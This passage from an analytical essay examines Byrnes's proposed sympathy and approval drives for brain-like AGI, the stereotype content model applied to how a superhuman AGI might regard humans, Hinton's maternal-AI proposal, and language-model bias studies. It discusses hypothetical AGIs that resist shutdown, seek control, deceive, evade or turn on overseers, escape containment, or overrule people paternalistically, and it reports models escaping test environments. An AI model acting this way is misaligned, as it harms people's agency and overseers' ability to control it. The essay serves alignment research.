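3. A setting for friend or enemy determines whether the other person's pleasure produces a positive or a negative reward.
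4. The brain's arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake, makes the reward larger or smaller. A man may feel equally friendly toward his neighbour and his boss, but react more strongly to his boss's moods.

Approval Reward needs no extra steps. Someone who makes eye contact with a child is usually thinking about her, and eye contact strongly triggers the detectors. So the child often registers other people's feelings when those feelings are about her, and she comes to want people to feel good about her in particular.

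### Paternalism from sympathy

Sympathy Reward depends on how other people feel, whether or not they agreed to what makes them feel that way. Byrnes points out that this gives people some motive to put an unhappy person, even against his will, into an experience machine, an imaginary device that provides a pleasant simulated life. It also gives them a motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into his drink, or to rescue him from a struggle he finds meaningful. Byrnes adds lobotomies as a historical example. Without the person's consent, any of these would be paternalism in Dworkin's sense.

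An AGI with Sympathy Reward and nothing to restrain it could act on this motive at an enormous scale. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin, or killing everyone and filling the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. The second scenario would no longer be paternalism, since the people killed would not benefit.

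Most human paternalists want more for people than pleasant feelings. A father will hold his daughter still for a vaccination, even though it upsets her, because he cares about her health. An AGI that cared only about feelings would value her health only for its effect on how she felt, and it would not object to comforting lies. It might keep the woman with dementia indoors by telling her every evening that her children were already home from school.

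Sympathy can also go wrong through ignorance. People tend to assume that others like what they like, so a sociable woman may drag her shy brother to parties to cheer him up. A very intelligent AGI would probably not make this kind of mistake for long, because it would notice that the person was miserable. But better knowledge would not stop it from putting people in experience machines, because they really would feel better.

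Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is the usual reason people don't act this way. A man who considers drugging a friend's drink also imagines what the friend and others he respects would think of him, and the thought is unpleasant. Over time, imagined approval develops into pride in being someone who respects other people's wishes.

This protection depends on whose approval a person cares about. Doctors performed lobotomies openly, and a doctor whose colleagues admired the operation would have had little reason to feel ashamed. His patient's disapproval might have mattered less to him, since according to Byrnes people care most about the opinions of those who seem important. Approval Reward may therefore do the least to protect people whom others already look down on.

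### How sympathy fails

People can also see someone suffer and feel no sympathy. *Social drives 1* describes five ways this can happen. The table lists them beside the reactions covered in earlier sections. Byrnes links these failures to dehumanization and indifference but does not relate them to the stereotype content model, so the right-hand column is an interpretation of his proposal.

| What the onlooker does | Effect on Sympathy Reward | Closest reaction |
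|---|---|---|
| Pays no attention to the person | None occurs | Indifference |
| Notices the person but does not see a person, for example by focusing on a deformity | None occurs | Dehumanization |
| Sees an enemy | It reverses, so that suffering feels good | Hatred, or contempt mixed with hostility |
| Sees someone unimportant | It becomes weaker | Contempt or indifference |
| Wrongly believes that the person is doing well | It follows the mistaken belief | None of these |

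Contempt is the hardest reaction to match to a drive. In Gervais and Fessler's theory, a contemptuous man doesn't mind if the person he despises suffers. This is closer to seeing that person as unimportant than as an enemy. But unimportance alone doesn't explain why an executive would be outraged to find a cleaner in the president's chair. Byrnes also proposes a drive to have other people fear or submit to oneself, which he treats as separate from the four signals, and it might explain the outrage better.

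Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting resembles warmth, and importance overlaps with competence because capable people can do more to help or harm others. If the comparison held exactly, people would feel only weak sympathy for a group that seemed friendly but incapable, but many people feel strong pity for a stranger's sick child, who can do nothing for them. Byrnes could reply that arousal also has innate causes, and that a child's crying may be one of them.

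People have a motive to avoid feeling sympathy, because another person's suffering feels bad and looking away can bring relief, just as helping can. A commuter who passes a homeless man every morning might cross the road, or persuade himself that the man is a fraud or has grown used to the cold.

Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever keep their attention on someone in trouble. Part of his answer is that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, which is an effect of Approval Reward. Anxiety, love or a general interest in other people can also hold their attention. An AGI with Sympathy Reward but none of these other motives might learn to avoid thinking about human suffering.

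### Which drives to copy, and toward whom

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines that researchers have already built a brain-like AGI that lies and cares nothing for people, and that its programmers have asked him what reward function to write instead. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction and offers his suggestions as the least hopeless he can find.

He would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two signals directed at enemies. Programmers could do this by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so the AGI always saw people as friends. The AGI could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim, without wanting the bully to suffer.

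Byrnes has one technical doubt about this plan. If the AGI worked out what people feel by briefly simulating their emotions, leaving out a major human emotion might interfere with the process. The AGI might then need some capacity for spite, either at a very low level or only during training. He also thinks programmers might find another way around this.

Removing the signals directed at enemies would prevent the AGI from enjoying human suffering, but it would not make the AGI care about humans. It could still ignore them, fail to see them as people, or find them unimportant.

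Programmers would also have to get the AGI's "moral circle" right, meaning the set of beings it sympathises with. Human sympathy starts from innate responses to things like faces, speech and soft touch, but experience and culture change whom people sympathise with. Almost everyone sympathises with relatives, nobody sympathises with bacteria, and people differ about flies. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300–800 BC, people in the Near East reacted to realistic statues as if they were alive, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols.

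An AGI that sympathizes with too few kinds of things might care as little about humans as humans do about bacteria, while one that sympathizes with too many might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would use existing recognition software to direct the AGI's sympathy toward human faces and voices. He would leave out animals and rely on humans to want them treated well, which he says humans mostly do when it requires no sacrifice. People's indifference toward cows suggests that this might give animals little protection.

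Good detectors would not permanently settle how an AGI regards humans. Byrnes thinks people constantly and unconsciously decide whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly according to which feels better. An AGI that kept learning might do the same, and come to regard humans much as some people regard bees.

### Whether approval would restrain a far more powerful AGI

Approval Reward works in societies where people can catch and shame one another. Byrnes was long undecided about whether it would also restrain an AGI that nobody could catch, and he presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

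The pessimist argues that Byrnes is honest because, when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could think of lies that nobody could discover, so it would never picture being found out. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

The optimist replies that people also care about approval they cannot obtain. A man may want to be someone Jesus or a cartoon hero would admire, even though he can't brainwash a cartoon character into admiring him. Byrnes's honesty is similar. He would hate to be caught in a lie even if the listener wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. His main motive therefore seems to be pride in being honest and correct rather than fear of displeasing anyone.

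The pessimist doubts that such pride can last without occasional contact with people who can object, since isolation and unchecked power both tend to make people behave irrationally or badly. The optimist says Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. Lee is weak evidence, because he is only one ruler and, as the optimist concedes, did not have absolute power. The optimist also suggests that programmers might be able to change whatever makes human pride depend on social contact.

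Byrnes tentatively concludes that pride in one's virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquired that pride in the right way. He gives the example of a proud wine connoisseur, who might have taken up wine because people he admired were interested in it. Or he might have loved wine from the start, come to admire others who knew about it, and then taken pride in being like them.

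Byrnes distrusts the idea of making an AGI honest by having it seek other people's admiration, because an AGI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would prefer to give it a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, hoping these would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He explains his own honesty this way, so the idea rests largely on his own introspection.

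Pride in honesty would also do more to prevent deception than paternalism, since an honest AGI could still tell a man that it was about to overrule him. Byrnes's preferred plan reduces this danger by having the AGI advise people about the risks from other AI systems and leave the decisions to them. He expects even this plan to fail, and warns that an AGI that cared too much about the future might escape and act on its own.

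The pessimist also fears that an AGI that followed social norms, but whose sympathy made it want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, might gradually shift those norms until people accepted a life of artificial bliss. The optimist answers that an AGI proud of its good conduct would notice this pattern and object to it. The optimist adds that Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive if it were very strong and have no effect if it were very weak, so some strength in between should influence the AGI without overriding its other motives.

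Byrnes now thinks the problem is not impossible in principle, though nobody knows the right strength. Even if programmers found it, the optimist's argument does not show that the balance would last as the AGI learned more and the world changed.

### Whether empathy needs a drive of its own

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy does not need a special drive. If he is right, an AGI might come to care about people to some degree even if nobody wrote Sympathy Reward into it.

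His argument starts from the fact that nobody can try every situation, so the brain learns to estimate how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. The brain also uses many of the same concepts for oneself and for others, because keeping two complete sets would be wasteful. When a woman sees a stranger burn his hand, her brain represents something close to burning her own. It wrongly predicts that something bad is about to happen to her, and her concern begins as a reaction to that prediction.

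This would explain why people empathise more with those who resemble them. Millidge thinks evolution and learning can then strengthen or suppress the basic response. He cites a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first showed empathy toward both groups and then suppressed it toward the other group.

Training on human writing might lead an AGI to represent human experiences much as it represents its own. But it would run in data centres and have no human body, which might keep the two representations separate.

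In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that the brain soon corrects such errors. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but one bite teaches him the difference. Similarly, watching a friend eat tofu does not feed the child, so his brain should learn that the friend's meals bring it no reward. Empathy that came only from this confusion would disappear in early childhood.

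Byrnes accepts that babies may briefly confuse other people's pleasures with their own, and that shared concepts may contribute to real sympathy. But he thinks sympathy can last only if a special mechanism keeps the brain from correcting this confusion.

His reply is persuasive about lasting concern, but Millidge's account may still explain smaller reactions, such as wincing when someone else gets punched. An unnecessary wince does almost no harm, so there is little pressure on the brain to unlearn it. But a harmless error does not explain why some people endure torture for the sake of others.

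Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, illustrate Byrnes's point with simple simulated agents. One agent could eat food or pass it to a partner that had no other supply. When the researchers rewarded the first agent only for maintaining its own energy, it rarely shared, even when it could observe the partner's energy. It shared regularly only when they added half of the partner's need to its own. It then learned to give food when the partner was hungry if it could observe the partner's energy, and gave more than the partner needed if it couldn't.

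The researchers point out that the outcome was close to inevitable, because passing food always put the first agent's own energy at risk. These small agents also lacked the rich set of shared concepts that Millidge's argument depends on, so the simulation is a weak test of his theory.

In a further experiment, relevant to how an AGI might read human feelings, the first agent learned how its own hunger showed outwardly and used this to interpret the partner's expressions. This relied on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way, which an AGI and a human would not do. Byrnes leans toward having an AGI watch many videos of people and having programmers then find and label the concepts it had formed for human emotions.

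In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, Matthew Barnett suggests a third source of concern for others. He thinks people learn that hurting others usually doesn't benefit them, and then come to see it as morally wrong. Byrnes objects that people also learn to use bookmarks without thinking it immoral to lose one's place. He attributes moral feeling to an innate drive to follow the norms of people one admires. Barnett replies that people see conduct in moral terms when others teach them to, and he suspects that they are mainly taught to see conduct that earns trust this way. If so, an AGI that never needed anyone's trust might never acquire such principles.

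### Doubts about the neuroscience

Byrnes becomes less confident as his 2024 essay proceeds. He is sure that the brain combines general learning with innate drives, but he calls his accounts of particular social instincts "much more new and speculative". He does not know exactly where the signal for thinking of another person arises, or which cells mark someone as a friend or enemy. His best guess for both is somewhere in the hypothalamus.

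Much of Byrnes's evidence is everyday experience, which other theories might explain equally well. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, people with a lot of one should tend to have a lot of the other, yet he finds that the two vary fairly independently. He attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. A woman who hardly notices people until they speak to her would mostly register their feelings about her, and so come to care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. This implies that people who are not easily aroused, such as thrill-seekers, should have a stronger desire for status relative to their compassion, but he has not checked whether they do.

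Animal research is also inconclusive. Rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly toward it, which fits the proposal. But Byrnes acknowledges that they may find the sound of a happy rat rewarding without simulating its feelings.

Programmers could still reward an AGI for human happiness and approval even if Byrnes were wrong about the brain. But they would have less reason to expect the combination to work, since he thinks Approval Reward can restrain Sympathy Reward mainly because it seems to do so in people.

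## Which reaction a far more capable AGI would have toward humans

Suppose programmers did give an AGI humanlike social drives, and it then became far more capable than any person. The stereotype content model suggests an argument about how it would react to humans, with four premises:

1. The AGI judges others by what they intend and what they are able to do.
2. It judges humans to be low in competence.
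3. Humans seem warm to it if their aims fit with its own, and cold if their aims compete.
4. The resulting emotion shapes how it treats them.

If all four are true, the AGI would pity and protect humans who cooperated with it and have contempt for humans who got in its way. Here, a state counts as pity or contempt if it affects the AGI's choices the way that emotion affects a person's, whether or not the AGI feels anything.

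### Whether an AGI would care what humans intend

People judge intentions because other people can help or harm them. A builder clearing a site doesn't consider the intentions of the ants there. If humans could neither help nor harm an AGI, it would have no practical reason to judge their intentions, and its likely reaction would be indifference, which the stereotype content model leaves out.

An early AGI would need people to run power stations and make computer chips, and people could switch it off or build a rival, so it would have good reason to work out who wished it well. That reason would weaken as machines took over the work, so the stereotype content model may describe an AGI's early years better than its later ones.

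A humanlike AGI might also keep judging intentions after it no longer needed to. People evidently do this even when there is no real threat. Participants in the wallon experiment reacted to the friendliness of an imaginary animal, and readers dislike villains in novels. But an AGI would have this habit only if its programmers had copied whatever produces it in people, and a mind that kept learning might drop it once it became useless.

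The model is also about stereotypes, which let people judge members of a group without getting to know each one. An AGI that talked to a man every day and had read all his letters would have little need for a stereotype of him. It might admire a nurse, despise a fraudster and have no particular reaction to humans as a group. It would still need some general view of humans for decisions that affect everyone, such as how much land to leave for farming. And if people seemed as alike to it as hens do to most farmers, it might not judge them individually.

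### Whether humans would seem incompetent

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects a very large gap in ability between AI and humans. In August 2025 he warned that AI systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). In October 2026 he said that machines might come to understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026).

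A large gap in ability would not by itself make humans seem incompetent to an AGI. People rate dogs and monkeys as highly competent, although both are far less intelligent than people, presumably because people judge them against other animals. An AGI might likewise judge humans against chimpanzees, or against what humans need to do to live well, instead of against itself. Humans would then seem competent, and if they also seemed friendly, the AGI might be fond of them as people are fond of dogs, though this would not make them its equals.

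Human authority could also raise the AGI's opinion of human competence. Humans would have built the AGI, might own the computers it ran on, and might have a legal right to give it orders. If it inferred competence from authority, as people do, it would judge the humans in charge to be competent. But people probably rely on that inference most when they know little else about a group. An AGI that worked with humans would see their mistakes constantly, so it would have less reason to judge their competence by their authority.

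The fact that humans made the AGI is a weaker reason for it to respect their ability. A man may be grateful to the mother who raised him and still know that, at ninety, she can't manage her money. His gratitude might make her seem kinder to him, though, so being made by humans could affect how warm an AGI thinks they are more than how competent it thinks they are.

Humans might also remain better at some things. At a conference in August 2026, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera and former head of Google Brain, argued that people have built up a great deal of context over decades of conversation and experience. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng sees no plausible way for AI to close this gap in context for many decades. His example was brainstorming, where an AI system may offer one or two decent ideas along with several ridiculous ones.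 This is evidence about current systems. Part of the advantage he describes is also access to information, and a company could reduce that part by letting an AI system follow its meetings and read its records.

If Ng is right, an AGI that surpasses people at everything is a long way off. But an AGI could surpass them at most things and still need them for a few. A surgeon may consider her mechanic very good at repairing cars without wondering whether he could replace a hip. An AGI might likewise think of humans as specialists and rate them as competent at what it needed from them.

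### Whether competition would make humans seem cold

Even for people, the link between seeing a group as a competitor and judging it cold is one of the weaker parts of the model, and fear and clashing values seem to matter too. An AGI might therefore judge human warmth mainly from other evidence, such as whether people lied to it or how they treated one another. An AGI that had learned from human writing would have read about a great deal of both kindness and cruelty.

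Hinton gives a reason to expect competition whatever the AGI's goals are. He thinks any smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A system can't finish a task once it has been switched off, and most tasks are easier with more control. People who wanted to keep the power to switch the AGI off would then be competing with it, even if they liked it and approved of what it was doing.

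People can compete with someone without ill will. A toddler takes his parents' sleep, money and free time, and they don't think he is malicious. An AGI that understood people well should be able to distinguish people who opposed it out of fear from people who wished it harm.

How much that understanding helped people would depend on what the AGI wanted. If it wanted people to flourish, it would count the food they ate as a success. But if it wanted their farmland for data centres, they would still be in its way, even if it understood why they needed food. Programmers could also try to prevent competition from making the AGI cold toward people. Byrnes would do this by making it always see people as friends.

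### Whether the emotion would decide the treatment

There is good evidence that people tend to help those who seem warm, but much less evidence for the BIAS map's other predictions. All of it comes from people who live under laws and among others about as strong as themselves. A man who despises drug addicts may do no more than cross the street to avoid them, because the police would stop him from doing anything worse. An AGI that nobody could stop might do far more harm with the same degree of contempt. But it might also be better than people at acting against its emotions, as a judge does when he gives a fair trial to a defendant he finds repulsive.

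An AGI could also harm people without any hostile emotion. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who considers these models amoral, not evil, because they were only trying to complete their goals. Goertzel was talking about current systems, but an AGI with social drives could do the same kind of damage while pursuing a goal without thinking about the people affected.

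How a group is treated may also shape how others judge it. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton said that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and so don't consider chickens worthy of rights, ABC Color reports. But people also eat chickens, and a low opinion of chickens' minds is convenient for anyone who wants to keep eating them. An AGI with a humanlike wish to think well of itself might take something from humans and then come to see them as stupid or malicious to justify what it had done.

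### Dependents, overseers and rivals for resources

The predictions in the table assume that the AGI judges humans by warmth and competence, considers them less competent than itself, and sees competitors as cold.

| How humans appear to the AGI | Perceived warmth | Predicted emotion | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative dependents | High | Pity | Help and protection, but also neglect |
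| Overseers who restrict it or shut it down | Low | Contempt, or envy if their authority makes them seem competent | Attack, with neglect if it feels contempt or outward cooperation if it feels envy |
| Users of resources it wants | Low | Contempt | Attack and neglect |

If an AGI ran a region's hospitals, and patients depended on it, thanked it and took its advice, then according to the model it would pity them. It would treat their illnesses with great care but might not ask them where to build the next hospital. However, if pity requires a misfortune, as the lack of pity for friendly Walloons suggests, the AGI might pity the sick and feel little for everyone else.

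A safety team might limit which computers the AGI can use and have the power to shut it down. If the AGI considers the team incompetent despite this power, the model predicts contempt, and the AGI would try to get around the team and leave it out of its plans. If the team's authority makes it seem competent, the model predicts envy. The BIAS map links envy to both cooperation and attack. This combination would be hard to detect, because an AGI that envied its overseers might work well with them for years and turn on them only when it no longer needed them.

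A humanlike AGI need not be capable of envy, however. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, sketches envy as a simple reaction in which an unhappy person's brain registers that someone else is happy and produces a negative reward. Programmers could leave this reaction out. The AGI might also agree with its restrictions. A trainee surgeon doesn't usually resent the rule against operating alone if she thinks it protects patients, and she may trust the consultant who enforces it.

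The third case is an AGI that wants the electricity, water and land that people use. It might see humans the way many Americans see welfare recipients, as people who contribute little and draw on a limited supply. The model predicts that such an AGI would feel contempt for humans, and would both attack and neglect them. That prediction could change if the AGI didn't blame people for what they use. It might pity humans because they can't help needing food, even while competing with them, but still blame them for watering golf courses.

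If a far more capable AGI drove people from their homes, indifference would be at least as plausible a reason as contempt, since a farmer can drain a marsh without despising the frogs. The people displaced might not care which it was, but the two attitudes would lead to different treatment elsewhere. An indifferent AGI would leave people alone wherever they weren't in its way, unless it had some use for them. A contemptuous one might still exclude or belittle them there, and would get angry with them more quickly over small inconveniences.

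A single AGI could move between all three cases. Suppose a city puts one in charge of its water supply. At first the residents are grateful, and it goes to great trouble to help those whose wells have run dry. Then, for the residents' own good, it starts limiting how much water they can use, and the city council votes to restrict its powers, which makes the residents its overseers. During a dry summer it wants more water to cool its own computers, and the residents' baths and gardens use water it could have had. The residents are no less able than they were at the start, and their intentions have hardly changed, since they still mostly want water and a say in how to share it.

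A new reservoir might end the competition, and the model predicts the AGI would then see the residents as warmer again. But Gervais and Fessler's theory suggests that the AGI's opinion would recover slowly, because people readily believe bad news about someone they despise. If the AGI had the same tendency, it might mistake an ordinary leak for sabotage. All three cases can also apply to one person, such as a woman who is the AGI's patient, votes to restrict it and waters her lawn every evening. How the AGI treated her might depend on which of these it was thinking about, as seems to happen when people judge groups with mixed stereotypes.

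### Whether pity would be good for humans

Most people would rather have a powerful AGI pity them than despise or ignore them. An AGI that pitied people would have a reason to feed them, cure their diseases and protect them from other AI systems. For someone with a painful illness, the help could matter far more than the condescension.

An AGI that pitied people could see misfortune in ordinary parts of human life that it didn't share, such as forgetting names, sleeping for a third of the day and dying at eighty. If someone told the AGI that he was happy as he was, it might decide that he didn't know any better and try to improve him against his will.

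He might also find it risky to refuse. Jackman thinks a dominant group's affection depends on deference, and if the AGI's pity worked the same way, people who objected to its help could lose its protection. Pity could also make people less capable, as it did some older patients. If they let an AGI run everything, they might lose the skills to run things themselves, which would confirm its low opinion of them.

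Humans would be better off with an AGI that felt compassion for them and gave them what Darwall calls recognition respect, which nobody has to earn through ability. It might still stop a woman with dementia from walking out into the snow, but it would not overrule a competent adult just because it was smarter.

### Hinton's proposal for maternal AI

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He thinks technology companies are wrong to aim for dominant humans and submissive AI, because systems much smarter than people will find ways round any control. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He would therefore try to make AI systems care about people even after the systems had become more powerful. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace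 me," he said. According to Egan, Hinton acknowledged that he did not know how to do this technically.

Maternal love is an attractive model for how an AGI might feel about humans because a mother's care doesn't depend on whether her baby competes with her. He takes her food, sleep and time, but she doesn't start to see him as an enemy. An AGI that felt this way about humans might keep caring for them when they restricted it or used resources it wanted. Maternal love also differs from pity, because a mother loves her baby even when he has suffered no misfortune.

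Hinton exaggerates, however, when he says that the baby is in control. A baby can get his mother out of bed by crying, but she decides how to meet his needs, and he can't choose his bedtime or refuse a vaccination. People under a maternal AGI might similarly be able to get its attention whenever they were unhappy but have no say in what it did. Good parents also prepare their children to manage without them, but humans might never catch up with the AGI.

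Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN at the 2025 conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should give up their dignity, whether by force or by choice. Adults put in the position of babies seem to give up much of their agency, so her objection would hold even if Hinton were right about the danger. But it leaves open how people would keep their agency once AI systems could outwit them. Buntz reports that a year later she described AI as a tool. If AI remains a tool, Hinton's problem doesn't arise, but he and Li disagree about whether it will.

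Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Softmax, recommended building collaborative relationships between humans and AI. In the stereotype content model's terms, this might keep an AGI from seeing humans as competitors. It would also leave people more freedom than a baby has. But collaboration usually lasts because each side has something to offer, and humans might eventually have little that a far more capable AGI needed.

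Other critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many mothers bond with their babies over time rather than immediately. This is partly an objection to the name, since fathers and adoptive parents also care for children. But if parental care grows out of months of contact and pressure from other people, programmers can't produce it by copying one drive. Hinton mentioned social pressure as part of what makes mothers care, and an AGI that nobody could punish or shame might feel very little of it.

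The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that machines could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how they behaved when their incentives changed. Real caring doesn't guarantee this either, since some parents abandon their children. People's safety would depend most on whether the AGI's motive to look after them lasted, and a motive might last without hormones. Thagard's argument is a stronger objection to the hope that an AGI would care as mothers do merely because its designers modelled it on them.

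Hinton developed the proposal in several talks in 2026. In Toronto he told an audience to think of AIs as mothers and humans as babies, and said this was the best idea he had come up with so far. He also argued that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. On one slide he proposed that AI should want humans to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. The slide combines concern for people with a low estimate of what they can do, which is close to pity. It may have been a joke, but it suggests that the maternal relationship could easily become condescending.

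Egan reports that he returned to Ai4 in August 2026 and said that people have to make AI systems care more about humans than about themselves. He said people might manage this because they are still in control. At the same event, Li objected to "doomerism" but also criticised purely utopian talk.

At the Starmus festival in October, Hinton considered what would happen if an AGI could rewrite its own code. He argued that a mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AGI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring. This is a good reason to think it would not deliberately remove its concern for them. The argument applies less well to gradual change, in which an AGI that kept learning came to see humans differently without choosing to.

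Hinton's argument also depends on someone having already given the AGI the right motive. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would consistently put human safety first. Even if they could give an AGI a maternal motive, they would have to specify whom it should care about. Mothers mostly devote themselves to their own children, and an AGI that felt maternal only toward one company's customers might treat everyone else as those customers' rivals.

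### Evidence from language models

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are the closest systems to a humanlike AGI that researchers can test now, but they are still not very similar to one. Nobody has built Byrnes's social drives into them, and output that sounds contemptuous may only reflect the human writing they learned from.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour items that other models describe. Five models each described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, then chose between an AI-written and a human-written description of each item. When GPT-4 had written the product descriptions, the five models chose its version 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The researchers warn that if businesses let such models choose suppliers or review applications, people who write without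 AI could be at a disadvantage.

The human comparison matters because AI-written descriptions might simply be better. In the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers to the human-written ones, by 167 choices to 88. The researchers therefore called the evidence of discrimination inconclusive for papers and relied on the results for products. They also described this early human comparison as small and preliminary.

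The preference need not involve any opinion of humans. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may not have been reacting to the author's identity. Similarly, a restaurant critic who prefers French food when he doesn't know who cooked it may have no prejudice against Italians.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published results to test whether each model especially preferred its own writing. After adjusting for how attractive each model's texts were to all five models, and for how much each model favoured AI writing in general, the extra preference for its own text was only 1.9 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = .14). The analysis would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points, but could have missed one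 below about 4.

This makes a shared taste in prose a more likely explanation than self-preference, though it doesn't rule out a preference for AI systems as a group. Żatuchin also cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. The choices were often unstable too. In the runs that recorded which description came first, the order typically decided about 40% of the items, which would not happen if the models had a consistently low opinion of one group.

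Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) studied attitudes to groups more directly in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or match people's preferences, favoured the in-group and disparaged out-groups, as did some of the models with further training. Models can therefore reproduce a human tendency to favour "us". But "we" in such a sentence normally refers to a group of people, so a model that completes it with praise is not necessarily favouring AI systems over humans.

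*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which is more relevant to paternalism, used language models to simulate users' questions and grade AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour that affect people's control over their own lives. It found that the assistants gave low to moderate support to human agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.

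Support for agency did not consistently increase with the models' capabilities or with training to follow instructions, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable AGI would automatically respect people's choices. But an assistant that makes a decision for a user may do so because users tend to like quick answers, not because it has a low opinion of their judgement. It may not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition either, since the user asked for help and can ignore the reply.

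A more direct test would have AI models rate humans and AI systems for warmth and competence, then choose how to treat the humans in a simulated task. Researchers could vary whether the humans were described as dependents, overseers or rivals for electricity. If the ratings changed with the description and predicted the treatment, the models would at least be following the pattern that the stereotype content model describes. They might still have learned that pattern from stories, such as science fiction in which robots see humans as kind but slow.
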